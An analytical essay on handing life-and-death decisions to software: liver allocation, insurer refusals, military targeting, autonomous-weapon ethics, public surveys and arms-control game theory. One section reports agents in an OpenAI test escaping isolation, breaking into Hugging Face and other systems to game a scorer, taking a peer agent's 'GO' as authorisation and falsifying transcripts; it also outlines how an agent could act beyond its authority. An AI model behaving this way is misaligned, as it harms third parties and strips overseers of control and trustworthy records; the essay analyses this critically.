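| Decision | Time pressure | Consent | Can it be undone? | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a liver | Hours for each liver, but years to design the rule | Patients choose to join the list, but not the formula | Another liver may come, unless the patient dies first | The UK review proposed one for priority |
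| Triage on the battlefield | Minutes | Often impossible to obtain | Rarely | None in time |
| Refusing nursing care | Days | Members accept a contract that may promise review by a doctor | Often, if a reversal comes quickly | Available, but most patients do not use it |
| Police killing | Seconds to hours | None | No | Only an investigation or lawsuit afterwards |

Time pressure is a weak excuse for poor review in most of the medical cases. A liver must reach its recipient within hours, but the health service has years to debate the formula for allocating livers and can test it on past patients. An insurer can keep paying for a few more days while a doctor examines a difficult case. If the doctor wrongly extends the stay, the insurer loses some money, but a patient sent home too early may fall and die. It would therefore be reasonable to let software approve care automatically but require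 a doctor to examine the case before any refusal.

Police have no equivalent of a temporary approval, so all the protection has to come before the shot or explosion, through training, warnings and a commander who is willing to wait. For a suspect facing a police robot, the nearest thing to an appeal is to surrender, so the operator must have a working camera to see it and be able to call off the attack up to the last moment.

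## Whether more capable AI would take more of these decisions

People already leave some life-and-death decisions to landmines, ships' missile defences and the UK's formula for allocating donor livers, none of which needs advanced AI. Anyone who claims that more capable AI will take more of these decisions therefore has to explain what greater capability would change. It could give people better reasons to hand over authority, or it could let a system act beyond the authority it has.

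### Handing over authority

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state through many small improvements in AI, without any sudden takeover. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and AI that replaces workers weakens this dependence. Applied to decisions over life, the reasoning goes like this:

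1. Software does part of the work, such as finding targets or estimating how long a patient needs care, faster, more cheaply or more accurately than people.
2. The organisation lets the software's output settle more cases, by changing the rules or by leaving staff too little time to disagree.
3. Rivals do the same because they fear falling behind.
4. People who no longer do the work themselves lose the skill to check it.
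5. Taking the authority back becomes slow and expensive, so the organisation keeps the arrangement and extends it to other decisions.

Automation gives armies a speed advantage, and the war in Ukraine shows how strongly an enemy can push an army to automate. Robin Geiss of the UN's disarmament research institute warned in October 2026 that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in military affairs, including the nuclear domain. Global Issues reports that he also described forces engaging an unprecedented number of targets each day, but we can't tell from that number how many of the decisions software made.

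Kulveit and colleagues argue that human skill would decline, but they do not measure it. Some evidence comes from a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*). When doctors there worked without the AI, they found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before its introduction. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the drop, and bowel examinations are very different from reviews of target files.

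Better software could also weaken human checking by making errors rare. If a later version of Lavender were wrong once in 1,000 cases, an officer who handled 40 names a day would see a wrong one about once every 25 working days and would have little practice at spotting it. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) likewise argues that the main danger is how AI changes the way human decision-makers think under extreme conditions.

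The handover of authority is the weakest step in the argument that more capable AI would take more of these decisions, because an organisation can get much of the benefit of better software while still leaving the decisions to people. Target lock on drones and the warnings to physicians in the Taiwanese hospital trial both left the final decision to a person.

Organisations do sometimes hand over these decisions, and the Israeli officers' account of Lavender suggests why. The army used a sample check of Lavender's accuracy to justify the handover, but the handover was attractive because review had to keep up with the number of targets. More capable AI could therefore increase delegation mainly by allowing organisations to attempt more than their staff can check.

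If more capable AI takes more of these decisions, better accuracy may not reduce the number of mistakes. An army that acts on 1,000 recommendations, of which 10% are wrong, makes 100 mistakes. If it cuts the error rate to 1% but acts on 10,000 recommendations, it still makes 100.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. This is a fair objection to long-range forecasts, but it matters less for targeting, because armies could extend their use of existing software even if progress stopped. In *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, Fortunato (2026) worries that each act of delegation can be rational, yet together they can separate formal human authority from effective control.

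### Acting beyond authority

A system could also take a decision that nobody meant to give it. The concern is mostly about AI agents, which plan and carry out long tasks using software tools:

1. People give an agent a goal and set limits on how it may pursue it.
2. The agent finds a way to pursue the goal outside those limits.
3. It gets past the technical barriers.
4. Nobody stops it in time.
5. It gains control of something that can kill a person, and uses it.

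Every step on this list except the last happened at OpenAI in July 2026, while the company was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls that were supposed to keep them off the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, an application on the cloud platform Modal, and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

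METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Faults in the test had made many agents' tasks impossible, and these agents were looking for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the scorer worked.

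The agents could already produce correct answers by cheating, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

The agents' written reasoning shows that some recognised the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway, while others refused. One agent paused because it had no authorisation to run code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as permission and continued.

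OpenAI could have intervened earlier. One of its teams had noticed agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, and *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI also had software that monitors models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In later experiments, the instructions and controls that OpenAI uses in its public products reduced the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure, in some cases by a factor of 100 or more.

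Those last two findings come from OpenAI, and METR did not set out to confirm them. METR's inquiry was also limited, because its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, to read more than 1,000 very long transcripts.

### What the intrusions mean for weapons

The agents broke into computers to get passing scores. They did not make lethal decisions, and the incident provides no evidence that an AI system would seek out a weapon or choose to kill somebody. The last step in this argument is therefore the weakest. An agent would have to reach a weapon's controls, which may not be connected to any network it can enter, and firing the weapon would have to serve its goal.

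The software in today's attack drones is also very different from the agents at OpenAI. A program that recognises trucks and steers towards them cannot plan a break-in. The incident is more relevant to language models connected to targeting systems such as Maven, especially if armies allow them to send orders as well as answer questions. An agent could also cause deaths without a weapon, for example by disabling a hospital's computers while looking for something else.

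The intrusions do show that telling a capable agent to stay within limits is not enough to keep it there. If a weapon accepts approval as a network message, an agent that can write to that network could send the approval itself or act on one sent by another machine. A switch that only a person can physically close would be safer, as long as no software can bypass it.

Records need similar protection. METR found that in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents had falsified small parts to make it look as though they had run different commands. If a weapon's software could edit its own log, investigators might not be able to tell who or what had chosen a target.

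People may also have too little time to intervene. When one of its most severe alerts goes off, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity that triggered it unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be fast enough for a research cluster, but the quadcopters in Ukraine's reported 2024 test took only about ten minutes to reach the area where they searched for targets.

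One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. It does seem to be a major warning shot for any organisation that gives agents broad access to its computers. For weapons, the evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that such agents should have no access to the controls that fire them.

### Reasons to expect slow change

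In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They distinguish between inventing a method, building a product with it and getting people to use the product. Factories, for example, gained little from electricity until their owners had redesigned the buildings and the work, which took nearly 40 years.

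"AI as Normal Technology", an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues that AI will be adopted most slowly where mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, needed only hours of play against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and gathering data, but this took over two decades because every round could hurt someone. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration, which supervises medical devices, slow adoption further.

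Narayanan and Kapoor also point to about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour in order to make decisions about them, such as criminal risk prediction. Most rely on decades-old statistical techniques. This is good evidence that advanced AI spreads slowly in such work, but it also shows that institutions will base serious decisions on very simple formulas. Software could therefore replace people in making these decisions even if advanced AI is adopted slowly.

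A larger difficulty is that the essay excludes military AI because of its classified capabilities and unusual dynamics. An article in Lawfare focuses on this exception and argues that armed forces around the world are "charging ahead" while most civilian sectors move cautiously.

The evidence from the United States is more mixed. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial intelligence and a reconfiguration of military power* reports that congressional drafts of the 2026 defence bill directed the Pentagon to integrate commercial AI and set up oversight of it. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* warns that a reorganisation of the department's AI leadership will add bureaucratic obstacles. A paper for the Carnegie Endowment (2026), based partly on interviews with experts in the American and Ukrainian forces, finds that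 AI plays a growing role in intelligence analysis and decision support, but expects wider use to be harder in physical systems such as autonomous drones. If so, AI will probably recommend more targets to American forces well before those forces have many weapons that choose targets themselves.

War can remove many of these obstacles. In *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, Ruzic (2026) blames institutions rather than technology for the American lag in military AI, and treats Ukraine's wartime adoption as a distinct system. An army losing soldiers every day has reasons to accept a drone that fails half the time, a failure rate no airline would accept. The obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are strongest in peacetime and in civilian life.

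Some people expect future AI to remove the obstacles too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their argument that highly capable systems could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. This could shorten the kind of redesign that took years with electricity. Greater capability would help less where the obstacle is a law, or where people can learn how often a system fails only by using it for a long time.

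In another reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that adoption is slow and that reliability lags behind capability, but objects to using these points to play down AI's impact. The objection is reasonable here because a slow handover could still end with machines making most targeting decisions, although it would leave more time to write rules.

### Commanders, rulers and the law

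Commanders have good reasons to want control. They are held responsible for attacks on their own troops, and they need to be able to stop fighting when a ceasefire begins or a plan changes. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that companies will find poorly controlled AI too error-prone to make business sense.

But a commander can want control over an operation without wanting to approve each target, and some leaders may see automation as a way to gain control. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. A ruler who fears that his troops will not fire on a crowd might take people out of the decision and use machines, because machines would obey.

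Law can reserve decisions for people, and in medicine it often does. A regulator can refuse to approve a device, and a patient can sue an insurer that promised review by a doctor. Such rules work less well when reviewers have only seconds for each case, or when the law exempts the most dangerous uses, as the EU's AI Act does with military systems. Still, a legal duty to decide gives officials a reason to resist pressure to approve everything, and courts can enforce that duty.

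### Why a high test score does not establish reliability

AI has become more capable. The agents that attacked Hugging Face combined several previously unknown security flaws, which would be difficult for most human experts. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had produced a correct answer at least once for 700 of the 898 tasks (78%) in the test they were taking.

Whether a system succeeds at least once is a useful measure of what an attacker might achieve, because an attacker can often keep trying, but a hospital or an army needs software that works nearly every time. A system that succeeds in 30% of its attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, but only about six chances in a million of succeeding every time. Even a system that is right in 99% of cases has only a 37% chance of getting through 100 cases without a mistake.

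A score can also measure the wrong thing. OpenAI's scorer would have accepted answers the agents got by cheating, so a high mark would not have proved that they could do the tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, although the exam rewards memorised knowledge more than the skills lawyers use with clients. GPT-4 is now an old model, but even a perfect score from a newer one would not prove that it had those skills.

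In medicine, the gap between test results and performance in hospitals has already put patients at risk. The American hospital software company Epic developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. The tool's inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In the test data, a prescription showed that a doctor already suspected sepsis, but the tool was supposed to give its warning before that point.

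Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the only sure way to measure an application's usefulness is to build it and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. The Taiwanese hospital trial did this and counted deaths, but armies have no close equivalent. An article in War on the Rocks warns that the Pentagon habitually reorganises around technology that doesn't yet exist, and argues that its leaders should demand proof that AI will be reliable in war. Exercises can supply part of that proof, but they take place where no civilians live, and the soldiers playing the enemy have much less reason than a real enemy to find the software's weaknesses.

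## The moral arguments for and against letting machines decide

No army has published the evidence needed to settle whether autonomous weapons spare civilians. We can still find out which moral objections depend on that evidence by imagining a case where the answer is known. Suppose an army plans 100 attacks in a populated area. The attacks will kill ten civilians if soldiers choose the targets and six if a machine does, and the military targets destroyed will be of equal value either way. Long experience supports both figures. However, the machine learned its behaviour from examples, and neither its makers nor its users can explain why it attacks one person and not another.

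The six civilians the machine kills need not be among the ten whom soldiers would have killed. The machine will kill some people whom soldiers would have spared, even though it kills fewer overall.

### Machines without fear or anger

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known argument for using such a machine, in a 2007 technical report and a book two years later. It runs roughly as follows:

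1. Soldiers sometimes break the law of war because they are frightened, angry or out for revenge.
2. A machine has no such emotions and does not need to protect itself.
3. Engineers could therefore build machines that obey the law of war better than soldiers do.
4. An army may use a weapon that obeys the law better than the soldiers it would otherwise send.

Arkin expected machines to behave better than people, though not perfectly. His evidence about soldiers included a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly damaging their property. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have done so.

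Arkin also proposed an "ethical governor", software that would compare each planned attack with the law of war and the commander's orders, and block any attack they forbid. A machine can also risk waiting before it fires. In his 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, gave the example of a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter. The soldier may shoot to save himself, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first.

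Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, objects that an army could have the claimed benefits of autonomous weapons without letting the machine decide. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of their fear. If software were better than people at telling civilians from fighters, it could advise an officer, who would still make the choice.

In our case, though, the officer cannot see the machine's reasons. If he overrules it whenever his own judgement differs, the number of deaths will rise from six back towards ten. He improves on the machine only if he has evidence that it lacks, such as a phone call from someone at the scene. Where there is time to get that evidence, Asaro's arrangement is better than either the soldier or the machine alone. Arkin's argument is strongest where there is no time, or where jamming has cut the officer off.

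Heyns's report accepts that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, but says they also lack the compassion and intuition that life-and-death decisions may require. *Crimes of dispassion*, an article on systematic killing, finds the case for more humane machines too abstract and idealised. It argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise their users as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. This is a serious difficulty for Arkin, since governments have often organised massacres calmly and in advance. Some soldiers refuse an order to shoot prisoners, and an ethical governor would also block the shooting, but the government giving the order could switch it off.

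The machine's lower death toll might also tempt states to use force more often. Heyns's report warns that if a state loses few of its own soldiers in war, it may fight more wars, and total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people. In our case, the benefit to civilians would disappear if the army made only two-thirds more attacks.

### A human judgement before each killing

Asaro rejects the idea that fewer mistakes would be enough. His argument, which other writers usually discuss under the heading of human dignity, has three premises:

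1. Killing a person is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary.
2. To avoid killing arbitrarily, a responsible person must make an informed and considered decision about each use of lethal force.
3. An autonomous weapon attacks without that decision.
4. Killing with an autonomous weapon is therefore illegitimate, however accurate the weapon is.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which Asaro defends by looking at how the law works. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under ICRC guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or injure protected people, would cause that harm in one causal step, and is meant to help one side against the other. Asaro thinks a moral agent has to interpret these tests, because applying them requires understanding what somebody is doing and why. He compares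 this with a trial, where due process includes the right to question the rules and to appeal to human understanding. In his view, a machine would not be an acceptable judge however well it performed.

Heyns argued that machines should not have power over human life because they "lack morality and mortality," according to JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013). The reference to mortality presumably means that only someone who can die can grasp what the victim is losing. Despite the headline, he was asking for a moratorium at the time, not a ban.

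The strongest objection comes from the civilians' point of view. Before the attacks, none of them knows who will die, so almost all would choose the machine, because it reduces their risk by 40%. It seems odd to say that the army respects them by choosing the method that kills four more of them so that a soldier can think about each death first.

Asaro could reply that respect involves more than a better chance of survival. If a court used a secret formula that convicted fewer innocent people than juries do, a person it wrongly convicted could still complain that nobody had heard the case. This is a good reply for courts and police robots, because a suspect has a right to individual treatment. It is less convincing in war, where a soldier may lawfully kill a sleeping enemy. A human attacker gives the sleeping man no hearing either, and differs from a machine at most in being able to decide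 to hold fire.

### Artillery, mines and triage scores

If dignity requires someone to consider each killing, it might rule out much more than autonomous weapons. A gunner who shells a map square often knows nothing about the individuals in it, and the shell cannot distinguish between them.

Defenders answer that a person chose that place and that moment, whereas Heyns (2017) writes that an autonomous weapon's on-board computers determine whom to attack and when. This answer works for a gunner who has good reason to think that enemy soldiers are in the square. When an army uses harassing fire, it shells a crossroads at irregular intervals through the night in case somebody is using it. The answer works badly here because, although a person fires the gun, nobody considers who is at the crossroads.

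Asaro can accept this result, because he says that a human decision is necessary but not sufficient. The person also needs time, training and information, and must be accountable. Someone who approves a stream of targets without those things "may be no better than an automaton". His argument would therefore count against careless shelling and the 20-second checks that Israeli officers described, as well as autonomous weapons.

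Asaro treats mines as precursors of autonomous weapons and cites the international ban on them as evidence that a treaty can make a weapon harder to sell and use. His position is consistent, although states banned anti-personnel mines mainly because they go on killing and maiming civilians for years, not because they cannot deliberate. He leaves room to exempt borderline systems such as missile defences, which is easy to justify when the target is another missile.

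Asaro's principle is harder to apply to medical scores. He says that similar arguments might apply to automated decisions to deny healthcare, which would cover an insurer that ended nursing care without a doctor looking at the case. The UK's formula for donor livers is different because there are too few livers, so some patients must go without one no matter who decides. A defender of the dignity argument can also say that failing to give someone a scarce organ is not killing. But the formula still ranks patients without anyone weighing their individual circumstances. If Asaro's principle applies at all, it supports a right to have a person review the ranking, not abolishing the score.

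Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, concludes that autonomous weapons can offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do so too. Sharkey therefore advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right, because the dignity argument is a good reason to require real consideration before any killing, but it does not easily explain why an accurate machine is worse than a careless barrage.

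### Who answers for a wrongful death

The philosopher Robert Sparrow asks what should happen after the machine has killed the wrong people. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. If a pilot had done this, prosecutors would charge him with a war crime. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, considers who could take the pilot's place in the dock and argues:

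1. A war is just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths that occur in it.
2. Nobody can justly be held responsible for deaths that an autonomous weapon causes.
3. It is therefore unethical to use autonomous weapons in war.

To support the second premise, Sparrow considers who might be held responsible. The programmers designed the system to make its own choices, and may have warned the army that they could not predict all of them. The commander ordered the mission but did not control whom the aircraft attacked. The aircraft cannot be punished in any meaningful way. In his view, then, there would be nobody to punish. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest statement.

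The usual objection is that somebody chose to use the weapon. According to *Warfare*, an operator may be a better candidate for blame than a tool, although blaming the operator can seem unfair if the tool behaved unpredictably. The operator's responsibility depends largely on what "autonomous" means. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, distinguishes a minimal sense, in which a weapon can do something significant without direct human oversight, from a very strong sense, in which it is a moral agent with free will. Today's weapons are autonomous only in the minimal sense, so a commander who sends one into a crowded market can be responsible for recklessness, just as if he had released a dangerous animal there.

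*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, objects that Sparrow's argument rests on an incoherent idea of autonomous weapons. If the machine makes its own decisions, it is unclear why it would not be responsible for them, and if it doesn't, the decisions are those of the people who built and used it.

Sparrow replies that a weapon that learns can be too unpredictable for its commander to control, yet still not be a person we can blame. He compares it to a child soldier. The commander who sends the child is responsible for sending him, but it is less clear that anyone is fully responsible for what the child then does.

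Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, also philosophers, argued in 2016 that autonomous weapons should be judged by whether they distribute risk fairly, rather than by whether someone can be held responsible. They compared the problem to engineering. Engineers know that a few bridges, brakes and aircraft parts will fail, and regulators set a tolerance, the rate of failure that society will accept. When a part fails more often than that, we blame the manufacturer, the regulator or whoever used it outside its limits. When a part fails within the tolerance, despite proper design and use, a death may be nobody's fault, and we do not conclude that it was wrong to build the bridge.

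One objection is that people who drive over a bridge benefit from it, while civilians in an enemy city did not ask for the weapon and gain nothing from it. Simpson and Müller's approach can answer this objection if soldiers would otherwise put the civilians in more danger. In our case they would, because the machine lowers the expected deaths from ten to six.

But even if fewer civilians die overall, the deaths can be unfairly distributed. Suppose the soldiers would have killed five civilians in each of two villages, while the machine kills six, all in one village. The total has fallen, but people in that village now face a higher risk. Perhaps the men there carry a farm tool that looks like a rifle from above. Since nobody can explain the machine's choices, the army might discover the pattern only by comparing the deaths in each village.

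The lack of an explanation also weakens the comparison with accidents. When a bridge collapses, investigators can usually tell whether a beam was defective. After our machine kills a farmer, they may not know whether his death was one of the six that the army had accepted or the first sign of a fault that will kill many more. Heyns's report suggests that a digital trail could help, but the trail would show what the machine detected and when it fired, not necessarily why it treated that image as a target.

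A state could also require a senior officer to accept responsibility in advance for everything the weapon does. This would ensure that someone faces consequences and give that officer a strong reason to be careful. But it would not fully meet Sparrow's demand that someone can *justly* be held responsible, because punishing an officer for a death that no reasonable person could have foreseen would make him a scapegoat.

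### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser offered an objection that does not depend on finding someone to blame. They imagine a racist who enlists in a just war because he wants to kill members of the enemy's ethnic group. He obeys the law and kills only lawful targets. Many people think there is something wrong with sending him, even though he does nothing that a better soldier would not do. Their argument can be set out like this:

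1. There is a strong moral reason to leave killing in war to those who can do it for the right reasons, such as protecting people from attack.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. There is therefore a strong moral reason not to let machines decide whom to kill.

One objection to comparing the machine with the racist is that he troubles us because he has bad motives, while a machine has none. Defenders of the comparison could replace him with a soldier who is as indifferent to killing as to any other task. That soldier is still disturbing, but perhaps only because we suspect he might do something terrible in the future. If a long record made us certain that he would not, much of the discomfort might disappear.

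*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* raises the same objection to this argument as to Sparrow's. If the machine is only a means for carrying out people's decisions, we should examine the reasons of the commander who sends it. A commander can have a good reason for using it, such as protecting civilians. Defenders of the argument can answer that his good reasons apply to the mission as a whole, but nobody has any reason, good or bad, for killing this particular person. That answer brings the argument close to Asaro's.

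Even if the argument succeeds, it does not by itself justify a ban. The objection is *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against using the weapon but other considerations can outweigh it. Saving four lives in every 100 attacks is a weighty consideration, and someone who would let those people die so that the killer has the right motives needs to explain why motives matter that much to the people at risk.

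Purves, Jenkins and Strawser also argue that moral reasoning cannot be written down as a set of rules, so a machine cannot reproduce it. This argument is stronger against Arkin's governor, which needs explicit rules, than against a system that learns from examples. Such a system might match people's choices even if no one could state the rule it follows.

### What better technology could and could not fix

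One of the most common objections to autonomous weapons is that software cannot reliably tell civilians from fighters. This objection is strong today, especially where lawful targets are rare and classifiers raise many false alarms, but it could weaken as the technology improves. It no longer applies if we assume that the machine is accurate.

The assumption is a weaker answer to the objection about proportionality, because the law judges each attack separately. Suppose five of the machine's six victims die in an attack on one empty lorry. The machine would still have a better total than the soldiers, but that attack could be unlawful if the deaths were foreseeable. Heyns's report notes that lawyers judge these decisions by the standard of a "reasonable military commander". The army would need records of individual attacks as well as the total to establish that the machine meets this standard.

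The machine's inability to explain its decisions is also a technical limit. Soldiers don't always explain theirs reliably either, since they forget, lie and invent reasons afterwards. But a court can test a soldier's account by questioning him, comparing his answers with other evidence and hearing from his comrades. If engineers could get equally testable explanations from the machine, investigators could tell defects from accidents, and much of the practical worry about responsibility would go away.

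Better explanations from machines would not satisfy Asaro, who requires a human judgement before the killing. They also would not give the machine moral reasons of its own. Heyns's concern about more frequent wars would remain and might grow, since a government could find it easier to defend using a weapon that was both accurate and easy to understand.

Asaro's argument is the main one here that would forbid even an accurate machine that could explain itself. It depends on the premise that each use of lethal force needs its own human decision. People who accept that premise have a reason to support a complete ban, but people can support strict limits without it, because the other arguments and the law require much more than a low average death toll.

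### What the public thinks

Surveys cannot settle these arguments, because a majority can be wrong about what is right, but they may matter in law. The Martens clause, which entered the law of war in 1899, protects people under the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience" in situations that treaties do not cover. Opponents of autonomous weapons often cite the clause, and Asaro wrote in 2012 that the public had strong and widespread moral doubts about such weapons.

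The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026). For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 adults online between January and March 2026, 1,000 in each of nine countries, with quotas for age, gender and region. Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 ("not at all appropriate") to 7 ("completely appropriate"). Three were non-lethal, such as finding enemy supply routes in satellite images. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and running a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

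Respondents also rated, again from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. The table shows the average ratings.

| Country | Machines should never decide over life and death without human control | Autonomous defence system is appropriate | Satellite analysis is appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 6.13 | 3.89 | 5.08 |
| Germany | 6.17 | 4.15 | 5.33 |
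| Finland | 6.12 | 4.22 | 5.04 |
| United States | 6.05 | 4.31 | 5.22 |
| France | 6.12 | 4.42 | 5.39 |
| Italy | 6.14 | 4.65 | 5.19 |
| Spain | 6.09 | 4.87 | 5.30 |
| China | 5.49 | 4.98 | 5.50 |
| Taiwan | 5.71 | 5.06 | 5.40 |

The autonomous system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the UK. This is hard to reconcile with the strong agreement in the first column. People may endorse a general principle and then make exceptions. The wording may also explain the result, because the question described a *defence* system that destroys "enemy units" on a battlefield. Respondents may have pictured incoming tanks, and Jungherr and colleagues expect that an offensive weapon would have met more opposition from people who object on principle.

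The averages may also overstate approval. Many people chose "cannot assess", including more than a quarter of the French sample for all six uses, and people with stronger objections to lethal autonomy were more likely to leave all six unrated.

Beliefs about AI in general predicted people's answers much better than moral principle did. Across the six uses, people who were one standard deviation more convinced of AI's benefits gave ratings 0.63 points higher on average, while those who were one standard deviation more opposed in principle to lethal autonomy gave almost the same ratings as others (−0.02). For the autonomous system alone, opposition was associated with ratings 0.17 points lower, and belief in AI's benefits with ratings 0.74 points higher. Surprisingly, people who saw greater risks in AI were slightly more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they feared that an enemy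 would have it. The survey took place at one point in time, so it cannot show what caused these attitudes. It also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more direct experience of war.

Opposition was higher in an earlier Ipsos poll, from 2018, in which about six in ten respondents across 26 countries opposed the use of lethal autonomous weapons in war. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which lobbies for a treaty against these weapons, commissioned that poll. The 2018 question covered every weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, whereas the 2026 survey described one system defending against enemy units, so the two results do not show that opposition has declined.

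## Why states need each other to keep a limit, and how compliance could be checked

A government could accept every moral argument against letting machines choose whom to kill and still allow it, because it fears fighting a rival that does. According to Kritski and Almeida, the United States and China, which resumed talks on AI in May 2026, each worry that restraint would give the other an advantage. A simple game shows how this fear can stop two states from keeping a limit they would both prefer, and what would make the limit hold.

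### Two rivals and one choice

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose between restraint, which keeps people in charge of selecting targets, and delegation, which lets weapons select them. The table gives A's score for each outcome, which combines lives, money and security. B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| A's choice | If B restrains | If B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Restrain | 3 | 0 |
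| Delegate | 4 | 1 |

If B restrains, A scores 4 by delegating and 3 by restraining. If B delegates, A scores 1 by delegating and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by delegating, whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Both delegate and score 1, although both would have scored 3 by restraining. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise made beforehand does not help, because each state would still gain by breaking it.

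### What changes when the game repeats

Rivals usually face each other for years, so a state that cheats now can lose its rival's restraint later. Suppose both states restrain until one catches the other cheating, and then both delegate for good. In each round, a state scores R = 3 for mutual restraint, P = 1 for mutual delegation and T = 4 for delegating alone. Let d be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with this one, so that with d = 0.9 a point next round is worth 0.9 points now. Let q be the chance in each round that the rival detects a cheat.

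A state that cheats for one round gains T − R. If its rival catches it, it loses R − P in every later round, and those losses are worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Cheating does not pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Restraint therefore holds if

q ≥ (1 − d)(T − R) / (d(R − P))

A state that escapes detection faces the same choice in the next round, so the condition rules out repeated cheating too.

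| Weight on the next round (d) | Score for delegating alone (T) | Detection chance needed (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | about 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 1.5 (impossible) |

In the top row, a state gains only one point by cheating and loses 18 if its rival abandons restraint, so even poor inspections are enough to deter it. An army that expects to lose the war by winter cares less about later years. With d = 0.5, that loss shrinks to two points, so the rival must catch half of all cheats to deter cheating. In the bottom row, cheating gains 27 points, more than the 18 at stake, so even certain detection would not deter it.

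Faster detection can help in that last case. Suppose the 30 points come from an advantage that builds up steadily over a year, and inspectors check every month instead of every year. About a 12% chance of detection each month would then be enough to deter a state that values the future as much as before. But if the 30 points come from a single surprise attack that wins a war, frequent checks help only if they uncover the preparations.

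### When automated forces misread each other

Delegating alone may not be an advantage, because automated forces could start a fight that neither government wants. The physicist Jürgen Altmann gives this risk as one of the main reasons to ban autonomous weapons (Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*). For example, if two fleets of armed, uncrewed boats faced each other across a disputed line, software on one boat could mistake a sharp turn for an attack and fire. The other fleet's software would correctly detect an attack and fire back within a second or two. Both fleets would then be under real attack, so even software that worked perfectly would continue a battle that began with an error. A human crew could make the same initial mistake, but an officer on the other side might use the radio before shooting back.

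Even a rare error is likely to happen eventually if there are enough encounters. If two rival fleets meet ten times a day and one encounter in 1,000 leads to a mistaken attack, the chance of at least one such attack during a 30-day crisis is about 26%. The two navies could not easily test for such errors beforehand, because rivals do not share their targeting software.

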